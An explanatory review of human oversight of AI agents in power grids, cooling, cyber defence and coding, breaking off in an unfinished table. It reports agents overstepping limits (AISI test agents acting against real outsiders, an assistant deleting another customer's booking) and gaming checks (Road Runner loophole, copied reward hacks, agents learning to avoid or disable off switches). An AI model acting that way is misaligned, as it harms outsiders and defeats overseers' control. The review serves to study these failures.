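*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) included a test in which an agent can press a button that disables its own off switch. It attributed the difference in how learning algorithms behave to whether they learn about the policy they are following (on-policy, like Sarsa) or about another one (off-policy, like Q-learning). *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this explanation is wrong, because one on-policy version of Sarsa ends up behaving just like Q-learning.

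| Learning rule | What it counts | Effect of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | Ignores them |
| Sarsa, first version | The next action the agent would choose | Ignores them |
| Sarsa, second version | The next action that actually happens | May steer away from situations where people step in |
| Evolution strategies, which favour policies with high scores | Total reward only | May do the same, or pick actions that don't trigger an override |

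An agent that steers away from overrides might hide from a supervisor or disable an off switch in advance. Developers can avoid creating this incentive by choosing one of the first two rules, but an agent that learns as if its chosen actions always took effect also won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

These results offer only a limited guarantee for a real grid. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the number of situations is finite and that the agent keeps trying every action in each one. Developers also train many language models with policy-gradient methods, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists as not safely interruptible without modification.

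Later research extended the idea to several agents that learn side by side and to drones whose operators temporarily take over. Much robot-learning research, however, began to train robots to learn from interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two such methods. RLIF penalizes the robot when a person steps in, while HIL-SERL saves the person's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. The paper's own method trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand control back, with a person as backup.

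Penalising an agent for needing help makes sense if the agent can avoid the penalty only by behaving well. It is riskier if the agent can influence what the supervisor sees. For example, a grid agent that could change how often a sensor sends readings might avoid interventions by making it send fewer.

### Blocking catastrophic actions during training

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested direct human control of a learning agent in three Atari video games. They defined one outcome in each game as a catastrophe. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every action in a slowed-down game, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones and penalized the agent for each attempt. The researchers then trained a neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

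In two games, the catastrophe was easy to recognise. In Pong, for example, it was moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen. Agents with oversight learned to play both games well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game.

The third game, Road Runner, was harder because an agent that lost a life at the right moment on the first level could replay it and score more points than on the next. Losing a life on that level counted as a catastrophe. The first Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner until its pursuer killed it, and the Blocker failed to recognise this version. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the Blocker's training data, which reduced the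 death rate to a twentieth of what it had been, but not to zero.

A penalty without blocking also failed. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game still attempted the catastrophe in about 1% of episodes. The researchers varied how it chose its actions and whether it kept learning, and the rate fell only when learning was off. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which further training overwrites a lesson that the agent no longer encounters. Operators therefore have good reason to stop an agent's learning before it goes into service, and to keep the hard limits in place even if the agent hasn't tested them for months.

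Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour with a simple formula:

watching time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of the catastrophe took a person about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per example. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken about 110 days. Supervision of this kind therefore takes longer as the agent improves, and eventually becomes impractical. For a game with more varied dangers, the researchers expected a person to need at least a year.

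The researchers suggested calling on the person only in unfamiliar or dangerous situations, and ThriftyDAgger, a later robot-learning method, uses novelty and risk to decide when to do so. This reduces the labour, but the experiment had another limit. A person with no skill at the game could prevent all of its catastrophes at the last moment, whereas the mistake that causes a blackout may happen hours earlier, when nothing on the screen looks wrong.

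### Agents that run a simulated power grid

*Learning to Run a Power Network* is a series of competitions in which agents keep a simulated grid working for days at a time. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) says the organisers see the agents as assistants to human operators. In 2021 the organisers added a test of whether an agent can tell when it needs help.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules of a competition for agents running a simulated power network. The agent chose every action, such as switching lines or changing how much each power station produced, and could send an alarm when it expected to fail. No real operator took part. The simulator represented an operator's attention as a budget of at most three alarms, which refilled at 1.5 a day. An alarm earned points if it came 10 to 60 minutes before a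 blackout, and the most at 35 minutes, which would leave an operator time to study the problem. People still chose the objectives, as the organisers based 70% of the score on operating cost and 30% on alarms.

The two best agents each survived 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner gave a valid alarm in five of its eight failures. In the other three, its alarm came only about ten minutes before the blackout, too late to count. The organisers note that some of the well-timed alarms were partly luck, because the agents had used up their budget and couldn't send another later.

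Marot and colleagues then attached rule-based alarms to two simpler agents. The better set of rules gave a valid alarm in 21 of 24 scenarios with an agent that did nothing, but in only 13 with an agent that used simulation to find remedies. An overloaded line reliably signals trouble if nobody is going to fix it, but not if the agent may be about to fix it. Operators can therefore rely less on simple warning signs to tell when a more capable agent will fail.

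The 2026 competition used a larger network with 186 lines. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios. The controller proposes actions using standard grid calculations, simulates most of them ten minutes ahead and compares the predicted results. It completed 706 of 764 practice scenarios, compared with 152 for a controller that did nothing. It made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and the simulator required one only every five minutes. This would have left a person over four minutes to review almost any decision, although the competition didn't test whether such a review would help.

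Learning contributed little to this result. A learned module that proposed actions brought no measurable gain, the best version of a module that ranked actions only matched the hand-designed ranking, and a learned policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. Other learning methods may do better, but a company that wants a fast grid controller should first check whether it needs a learned one. Engineers can read this controller's rules, which stay the same unless somebody edits them.

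One of its tactics also shows that a good score doesn't always mean good operation. The simulator cancels an attack in a region if one of the lines that an attacker could target there is already out of service, so the controller kept one such line disconnected in each region. This reduced attacks across the practice scenarios from 2,378 to 62 and raised completions from 679 to 706. On a real grid, an attacker could choose another line and benefit from the reduced spare capacity. The researchers designed this tactic and explain it openly, but a learning agent could find a similar one by trial and error, and an operator who saw only the score would think the agent was running the grid well.

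The simulators are simpler than a real grid in other ways too. In 2021, agents saw the complete state of the network at every step, and the simulated opponent disconnected only one line at a time, from a set of ten. A scenario also ended as soon as any customer lost power, so agents were never tested on choosing which customers to cut off to keep power on for the rest.

### Electricity, rail and air traffic

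The 2026 competition is named after AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how people and AI could share decisions in these sectors, based on a workshop with grid, rail and air-traffic organisations. The article covers intended uses and does not report measured results.

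| Sector | What the AI would do | What people would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines | Which action to take |
| Rail, joint mode | Suggest or check new schedules after a disruption | Schedules, together with the AI |
| Rail, automated mode | Detect problems, reschedule trains and carry out the changes | Which trains have priority and how much delay is acceptable |
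| Air traffic | Predict when to split or merge sectors of airspace | Whether to accept a plan, unless the system acts automatically |

In the automated rail mode, people no longer choose what happens to each train, but they still make the strategic decision about whose delay matters most. Air-traffic supervisors currently decide how to divide the airspace without an integrated support system. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) notes that people are ultimately responsible for air traffic safety.

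Mussi and colleagues also define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect at 14:15 and rerouting the power takes five minutes, someone has to decide by 14:10. That person has ten minutes to think if the alarm comes at 14:00, but only one if it comes at 14:09. Designers could use this to determine which kinds of action a person has time to approve.

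A separate British project tests agents on simulator exercises that a regulator has certified for trainee air traffic controllers, and expert instructors help judge the results (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026). *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a related simulator in which controllers can take over individual aircraft and inspect an agent's planned manoeuvres if the agent supplies them. That paper acknowledges that automatic scores don't fully capture whether an agent's intentions were appropriate, so the instructors' judgement matters. An instructor would probably object to a tactic that works only because of a quirk in the simulator. But exercises designed for people test for the mistakes people make, so an agent could pass them and still fail in a way that no trainee would.

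### Data-centre cooling

Google's data centres are a rare case in which a learning system moved from advising operators to running real equipment. In 2016, the system recommended settings for pumps, fans and chillers, and operators carried them out. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and by 2018 Google had let the system control the equipment directly.

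DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, explained the arrangement that year. Every five minutes, neural networks used data from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain, then chose the most efficient remaining action that met its safety constraints. The local control system checked that choice against limits set by the operators before carrying it out. Operators could take back control at any time, and ordinary rule-based control would resume.

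People therefore stopped choosing individual settings but still set the limits and kept the right to end the arrangement. DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from about 12% at launch to about 30% some months later, as the system gathered more data. DeepMind had deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings for safety.

The system ran real equipment, so an overly optimistic simulator can't explain the savings. The arrangement is harder to copy on a power grid because a data centre warms up over minutes, has a well-tested fallback and belongs to one company, which sets the limits and bears most of the loss if they are wrong.

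### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up behaviour from each other after training has ended. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written only to pass the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, which marked code as accepted if it passed. The models' weights stayed fixed across the 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, so any change in behaviour came from what the agents read.

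These results come from several experiments with one OpenAI model:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line stating that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The last figure, 34%, could partly reflect cheating that would have happened anyway. In another experiment, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen any teammate's work, after reading only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Better evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", though far fewer did so than when it was labelled "accepted".

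Correcting agents one action at a time has a serious weakness. When one agent cheats, the others get a working method and a hint about what the team tolerates, and rejecting the action removes only the hint. Suppose several grid agents share a log, and one hides an overload by changing how it averages the readings. An engineer who blocks the action protects that line, but the method stays in the log for the other agents to copy.

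Warnings worked better if they came early. When the record had no labels, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. When the warning came after the cheat had been accepted, 82% still cheated. A note in the record made almost no difference. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops cheating from spreading. A company that tried this should move the rejected cheats to a log that only auditors can read, since people still need to know what the agents attempted.

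Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. Restarting an agent may therefore correct it better than blocking its next action, if the notes are clean.

The effect did not appear in every model or on every problem. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, followed the rule every time and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages can't be applied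 to a control room.

Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that an agent working on mathematical proofs found a way to redefine symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution about such cases, because agents that shared exploits on a message board would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher controlled what each agent saw.

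### When to retest and when to take back control

An agent that keeps learning can drift even if the world around it stays the same, as the Pong agent did when it forgot what to avoid. Some causes of drift are known in advance, and these should trigger a retest before the change takes effect, whether or not the law requires a new approval. They include retraining, a new sensor, a new power station, a change to the agent's limits or memory, and new loads such as AI computing. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, explains that AI computing makes a data centre's heat and power demand fluctuate rapidly, and that air cooling alone can't keep up with racks that draw more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts. A cooling agent that had worked well on older equipment would need a retest in such a data centre.

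A retest should run the old and new versions on the same scenarios, and ten scenarios are too few to choose a version for a real grid. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller accepts new settings only if they do significantly better than the current ones in such a paired test. During development, it adopted an alternative that won by 16.5 points on ten scenarios. On 208 other scenarios, the score rose by only 0.78 points, which could easily be chance. In the final round, the same alternative lost by 4.2 points.

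The test should also include bad data. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) disturbed the inputs of a grid agent on a small simulated network, and measured how far its performance fell and how long it took to recover. With one level of random disturbance, the agent survived about 95% as long as it did with undisturbed inputs. A more targeted method caused longer declines and recoveries. An operator could set limits on the fall in performance and the recovery time, and withdraw any version that exceeds either.

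Operators can detect unexpected drift only while the agent is in service, for example from a rise in errors. Suppose an agent made errors in 1% of its tests and takes 200 actions a week, so its operator expects about two errors a week. If six or more errors in a week trigger a retest, an agent whose error rate hasn't changed will cause slightly less than one false alarm a year. If the error rate triples, the trigger has about a 55% chance of catching this in any given week, so it will usually do so within two or three weeks. This works only for errors that people notice, and it is far too slow for errors that could cause a blackout.

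Operators need a warning sign that appears before a failure, and watching only for overloaded lines may miss the danger. Krame Kadurha and colleagues studied scenarios that ended because the controller could no longer balance generation within the power stations' limits. The load on the busiest line was no higher in these than in successful scenarios, but the power stations could still reduce their output by a median of only 79 megawatts, compared with 151 in successful scenarios.

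Before taking full manual control, an operator who gets a warning can stop any learning and restore the last version of the agent that passed its test, then narrow the agent's limits or let it only advise. Full manual control is appropriate if the agent breaks a hard limit, if its sensors can't be trusted, or if conditions have moved well outside those in the test, as when an attacker changes tactics against an agent that responds to intrusions. It also requires engineers who are in practice and an alarm that leaves them enough time to decide. If a power line will disconnect in one minute, a simple automatic rule that engineers have already tested is a safer fallback than a person who has only just started to assess the problem.

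## Tests of agents in vulnerability assessment and cyber defence

Unlike storms and worn-out equipment, people who attack a grid's computers watch how an agent defends it and change their plans in response. More of these attackers now use AI. Companies can use agents to find weaknesses before an attack and to respond during one. Finding weaknesses beforehand is called vulnerability assessment, and it has six steps.

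| Step | Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising and scoping | What may the tester touch, and how? | The owner's permission |
| Searching | Where might a weakness be? | Technical skill and persistence |
| Confirming | Is the weakness real? | A safe way to test it |
| Ranking | Which weakness could do the most harm? | Knowledge of the plant |
| Repairing or accepting | Is the repair worth the interruption? | Authority over the risk |
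| Disclosing | Who needs to know, and when? | Duties to suppliers, customers and other plants |

Agents have improved most at searching and confirming, where a computer can often check the answer. There is much less evidence on how well they handle the other steps.

### Authorising and scoping a test

Before anyone tests a system by attacking it, the owner has to give permission, normally with a list of the machines, hours and techniques allowed and the conditions for stopping. Human testers fill gaps in the list with common sense. They know, for example, that permission to attack a practice network doesn't extend to a stranger's software project.

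An agent may not respect that limit, as the incident of the malicious code and the fake identities showed. It happened in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents open internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

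Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. Some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Nine in 43 therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere.

The agents were trying to complete the exercise. AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need the instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within its scope, but agents also went out of scope when their instructions were correct. AISI concludes that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

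Whoever approves the start of such a test in practice approves everything the agent can reach, so the network has to enforce the scope. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. In October 2026, US agencies published voluntary advice on containing models during tests (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). It would be impractical for a person to approve every step of 122 long runs, but an agent could ask for approval before it sends or publishes anything outside the practice network. These requests would be much rarer, and a reviewer could refuse one without understanding the whole attack.

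AISI also lacked monitoring designed for the exercise. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of that alert, so a faster stop button would have helped much less than an earlier warning. AISI is now building monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

Agents can exceed their authority in ordinary use too. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises on cyber security, describes a report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system to get around a time limit and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it couldn't undo the removal. The user could authorise a booking but had no right to give away someone else's place.

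### Searching for weaknesses and confirming them

The best public results on searching come from the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) describes the final, in August 2025, as the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis. The organisers had planted flaws in real programs, so they could count what the systems missed. DARPA reported a large improvement in one year:

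| Planted flaws | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37% | 86% |
| Repaired | 25% | 68% |

The final percentages are somewhat uncertain because sources give different totals. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from a US health research agency that supported the contest, reports 54 flaws found and 43 repaired in 63 challenges, which matches the table. DARPA staff later put the number of planted flaws at 70, which would lower the shares to 77% found and 61% repaired, still a majority in both cases.

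They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced repairs for 11 of them. DARPA reports an average of 45 minutes per repair and about $152 per task. After the final, DARPA offered the seven finalists up to $1.4 million in total to use their systems on important open-source software. The finalists had found 83 more flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Although these counts don't show how many real flaws the systems missed, they suggest that searching is becoming cheap enough to repeat often. At $152 each, 1,000 tasks cost $152,000, less than many companies would spend on a small security team. A company that searches this much has far more findings to deal with, so the steps after the search take up a larger share of the work.

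An agent can confirm a flaw fairly easily in this setting by running the program on a suspicious input and seeing whether it crashes. Confirming that a repair is correct is harder. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the automatic checks, and a faulty repair to a controller's software could pass them too.

The contest covered programs whose code the systems could read. A grid company often can't read the code in its controllers because the supplier keeps it secret. It also needs to know how weaknesses in several machines combine, which contests on single programs hardly test. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test this better, and agents have advanced quickly on them. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.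 There is little reason to expect agents to remain worse than most human testers at this kind of search.

### Why a test can stop a live controller

Searching a live plant for vulnerabilities is risky even if the tester intends no harm. An industrial controller is a small computer that, many times a second, reads the sensors, works out what to do, and sets the valves and motors. Many plants use decades-old controllers that have little memory and run network software designed for a few trusted machines.

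A scanner looks for weaknesses by sending requests and studying the replies. If it sends too many requests, the controller may spend so much time answering that it can't finish its loop on schedule. An unexpected request may also trigger a fault in the old software. Many controllers have a timer that detects a missed deadline and halts the program, which puts the equipment into a preset state. A fault that would delay an office worker by a few minutes might stop a pump in a waterworks.

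Testers can reduce this risk by listening to the plant's normal traffic without sending anything, but they will miss weaknesses that only show up when a device replies to a message from the tester. They can also test a copy of the network. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that sells cyber-security services, builds laboratory replicas of industrial networks, partly because operators strictly control changes to the real ones. Anthropic reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used its model Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, in far less time than a human expert would have needed.

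A replica of a water plant is a good place for an agent to work freely, because mistakes there don't interrupt the water supply. But the replica may differ from the plant. A contractor may have left a temporary connection in the plant, or an engineer may have changed a setting during a fault and never recorded it. Someone who knows the site therefore has to check whether weaknesses found in the replica also exist in the plant, and whether the plant has others.

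*SoK*, a review of AI and infrastructure security by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), finds a similar mismatch between research and practice. Many studies assume that defenders can test a system offline and see how it works, but operators have to keep the service running with old equipment, components they can't inspect and few opportunities to test.

### Repairs that wait for an outage

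A software company can often install a repair the day it is ready. At a plant, engineers usually have to restart the controller, which stops the process it runs. They also have to test that the repaired controller still works with the machines around it, including the safety equipment. So they save such repairs for a planned outage, when the plant stops for maintenance anyway.

If a plant has one planned outage a year, a flaw that an agent finds on a random day will stay unrepaired for six months on average, even if the agent writes the repair in 45 minutes. Faster agents can shorten the search and prepare the tests, but they can't make the outage come sooner. Until then, the company can restrict who may connect to the controller and monitor it more closely, which lowers the risk without removing it.

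With hundreds of findings and one outage, the company has to choose which flaws to repair. ASD's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* warns that finding vulnerabilities doesn't by itself improve security, and suggests using AI to rank repairs by severity, whether attackers already have a way to exploit the flaw, and the effect on operations. Agents can gather the first two kinds of information from public records, but the effect on operations depends on the plant.

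Suppose a flaw in a billing server has a 20% chance of causing a $1 million loss this year, and a flaw in a pump controller has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million flood. The expected losses are $200,000 and $500,000, so the pump controller should be fixed first. If a standby pump would reduce the flood damage to $10 million, the expected loss from the controller flaw falls to $100,000 and the order reverses. An agent that reads the equipment register will see a standby pump listed, but the engineers may know that it has been broken since spring.

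Agents could probably learn much of this if companies recorded it, so knowledge of the plant is a weaker reason for human control than authority over its risks. With the standby pump broken, waiting six months for the outage costs about $250,000 in expected losses. If stopping the plant early costs $400,000, waiting is cheaper on average, but it leaves a 0.5% chance of a flood whose victims never agreed to the risk and may not recover their losses from the company. An agent can calculate these figures and show how they change with different assumptions, but a person with authority over the risk should decide whether to accept it and put their name to the decision.

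Companies also have to decide whom to tell about a flaw. If it is in a controller, the supplier and other plants that use the controller need to know, but publishing the details helps attackers while those plants wait for an outage to fix it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers reported the real flaws privately to the software's maintainers, who had already found one of them independently and repaired it.

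That coincidence shows that secrecy offers limited protection, and it will offer less as searching gets cheaper. If one agent can find a flaw for a few hundred dollars, an attacker's agent may find it too. This strengthens the case for telling suppliers quickly and for giving other plants advice they can follow before their outage. Agents can write the reports and trace which plants have the affected equipment. People still need to decide when to publish, because the date shifts risk between plants that can repair the flaw now and plants that can't.

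### How much time defenders have

When an attack begins, a company may have only minutes to respond. In a test that Booz Allen published in October 2026, AI models attacked a laboratory version of a manufacturing plant with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models achieved all eight objectives without any engineering documents. They had to stop for human approval before any physical action.

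In one run, a model got from the perimeter to the control zone and acted there in just over 16 minutes. Townsend (2026) notes in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that this time is measured from when the perimeter is compromised, so it doesn't include the time an attacker would need to get that far. Pogorelec says the work used to take several specialists days.

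Booz Allen sells defences against such attacks. One fast laboratory run doesn't show how long an attack on a real plant would typically take. Much of the models' success came from ordinary weaknesses, such as default passwords, that a well-run plant would have fixed. Firewalls and other protections slowed the models or raised alarms, but the models often found another way. The result is good evidence that an attack can take minutes, but it isn't a reliable guide to how often one would succeed against a careful operator.

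Attackers have used AI outside the laboratory too. Pogorelec describes an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations in which commercial AI identified a water-sector system as a possible route to industrial equipment. The security firm Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

Human procedures can be much slower than these attacks. In research for one of its products, Booz Allen found that a traditional security team took 45 minutes to go from the first alert to the commander's approval, while its automated attacker took over the office network in six minutes. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Warns AI-Enabled Cyberthreats Outpacing Defenses in New Report*, attackers in 2025 took less than 30 minutes on average to get into a system and spread, while security teams took days to deal with an incident.

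Much of the 45 minutes may be spent passing the question up a chain of command, so these times don't show that people are too slow to decide. Suppose an attacker needs 16 minutes to reach the controls, an alarm sounds after four minutes, and disconnecting the control network takes one minute. That leaves 11 minutes to decide, which could be enough for an engineer on shift who already has the authority. If the attacker needs only six minutes, the engineer has one minute to decide, and an automatic response is probably safer.

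A company can therefore gain time by giving authority to someone closer to the controls before it gives any to an agent. It can also slow the attacker down. In Booz Allen's test, one gateway had live connections to 14 control devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Securing that gateway first would protect all 14 devices and might give responders several more minutes.

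### An agent that decides whether to reboot a running process

If even the engineer on shift would be too slow, the company can let an agent respond on its own. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained such an agent on an emulated plant with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network packets, the small units in which computers exchange data. One count covers traffic between the main parts of the network, and the other five cover traffic to and from each computer and controller. The agent doesn't see what the packets contain or what is happening in the tanks.

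It uses these counts to estimate how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, or reset one computer, one tank process or everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its password and network address, which shuts the intruder out but can interrupt the process.

Le and Stadler attacked the emulated plant over 14 days of running time and recorded 40,000 sets of counts. They used these to build a simulator in which the agent practised by reinforcement learning. Its practice covered five million decisions, which would have taken almost five years at the real pace but took about an hour on a laptop processor. The agent learned to minimise a total cost, which included these items:

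| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Intruder controls a supervisory computer | 1.5 per period |
| Intruder has also learned how it controls the tanks | 3.5 per period |
| Intruder has corrupted a tank process | 10 per period |
| Agent resets one computer | 2 |
| Agent resets one tank process | 3 |
| Agent resets everything | 12 |

Le and Stadler tested the trained agent on the emulated plant against three kinds of attacker, running 20 trials of 50 minutes for each. The best version performed almost as well as an ideal agent that could see exactly what the intruder had done. It did somewhat worse on the emulated plant than in the simulator, which they had expected because the simulator is simpler.

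How cautious such an agent should be depends largely on the penalty for an unnecessary reset. A simple rule would reset a tank process when the expected damage in the current period exceeds the reset penalty. With damage of 10 and a penalty of 3, it resets when the chance of corruption exceeds 30%. At that threshold, seven resets in ten would be unnecessary. If the penalty for an unnecessary reset were 8, the rule would wait until the chance reached 80%. The trained agent has reason to act sooner than this rule because it also considers the damage that would continue in later periods. Its total penalty doesn't show how many of its resets were unnecessary.

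For a real plant, people would have to set these figures, and a single penalty for every reboot would be too crude. Restarting a controller that is only monitoring a full tank may do no harm, but restarting it while a chemical is flowing in could spoil the water or cause a spill. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they haven't yet modelled operational safety, and they assume that every reset takes effect immediately. The agent is promising at detecting an intruder's progress, but nobody has shown that it can identify when a reboot is safe.

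The agent's estimates also depend on a description of how attackers behave. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that how close the agent comes to the ideal version therefore depends on this description too. Against an unfamiliar attacker, it might fail to react or reset the wrong machine. An attacker who learned how it worked might even produce suspicious traffic to make the defence itself interrupt the plant. Le and Stadler didn't test the agent on other networks or types of attack.

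The agent also had less information than ideal. A full model of how traffic depends on the state of the network would have required about 100 million measurements. Collecting one every 30 seconds would take 95 years, so Le and Stadler modelled only how traffic depends on what the attacker is doing.

An engineer who had to approve each reset would gain little from seeing the same six counts. Pogorelec suggests displaying the probability that an intruder has taken over each machine. A plant could build that display without a learning agent. The engineer, unlike the agent, also knows what the tanks are doing. A plant could reasonably let the agent reset a supervisory computer by itself if the plant can run safely without that computer for a few minutes, and require the engineer's approval before the agent interrupts a tank process.

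### Setting limits and escalation thresholds in advance

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) proposes rules for dividing decisions between people and AI agents on smart grids, which are power grids with extensive digital control. An "autonomy envelope" lists what an agent may do without approval, such as isolating part of the network or blocking suspicious traffic. It also lists equipment that the agent may not alter by itself except in an emergency, such as the relays that protect power lines. Each permitted action has a time limit, and the agent has a safe mode to fall back on if its sensors fail.

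Within the envelope, the agent must refer a decision to a person if any of four conditions holds:

time > limit, or confidence < minimum, or risk > maximum, or effect on others > maximum

The last condition covers effects outside the company, such as a disruption to a neighbouring country's grid. The agent may take only limited actions while it waits for an answer. This is an advantage over ordinary approval, in which the agent waits without acting, because a company with a slow chain of command still gets some protection.

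The proposal also helps with accountability. Yazdinejad and colleagues accept that nobody may have approved a particular action when it happened, and they want records that let an outside auditor trace it to an authorised policy. Whoever approves that policy usually has time to question engineers about it, so they can fairly be held responsible for the result.

Yazdinejad and colleagues partly overstate the case for letting an agent act without approval when they write that a grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds. An electrical fault can require that speed, and protective relays already provide it. The attack in Booz Allen's laboratory took minutes, and Le and Stadler's agent acts every 30 seconds. Once an attacker has reached the controls, a malicious command can take effect almost instantly, but a fixed limit on the equipment is a simpler defence than an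 agent that has to interpret the situation. Many intrusions could leave time for a person to take part in the decision if someone detects them early.

Choosing the thresholds is harder than it looks from the formula. Suppose each of the four conditions is triggered unnecessarily by 2% of actions, independently of the others. The agent then asks for help needlessly on nearly 8% of its actions, or about 39 times a day if it takes 500 actions daily. People could easily miss a necessary request among these. Raising the thresholds reduces the requests but lets through more actions that a person should have seen. Yazdinejad and colleagues recommend measuring both kinds of error, but their smart-grid case is invented, so it provides no such measurements.

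Two of the conditions also depend on the agent's own judgement. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that language models often misjudge their own accuracy, and an attacker has reason to make a harmful action look safe. As with handovers in a crisis, a trigger outside the agent is more reliable. For example, a separate program can count how many substations the agent has isolated and stop it at two. The agent's estimate could still trigger a referral, as long as a high estimate never removes a fixed limit.

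The company also has to decide what happens if a time limit runs out before anyone replies. If the isolation ends automatically, an attacker can wait for it to end, but if it continues, a false alarm could leave a substation without remote control all night. The better choice depends on what the substation supplies and how quickly a crew can reach it, so the company should decide for each substation before an attack.

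## Logs, staged trials and surveys from real use

An escalation threshold sends a decision to a person, but that person may not consider it carefully. Developers of coding agents can partly observe how users handle these decisions, because their software records what users approve, refuse and interrupt.

### What users of a coding agent approve and interrupt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users could also let it work without asking, and they could interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of use in late 2025 and early 2026, found that users did both more often as they gained experience.

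| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
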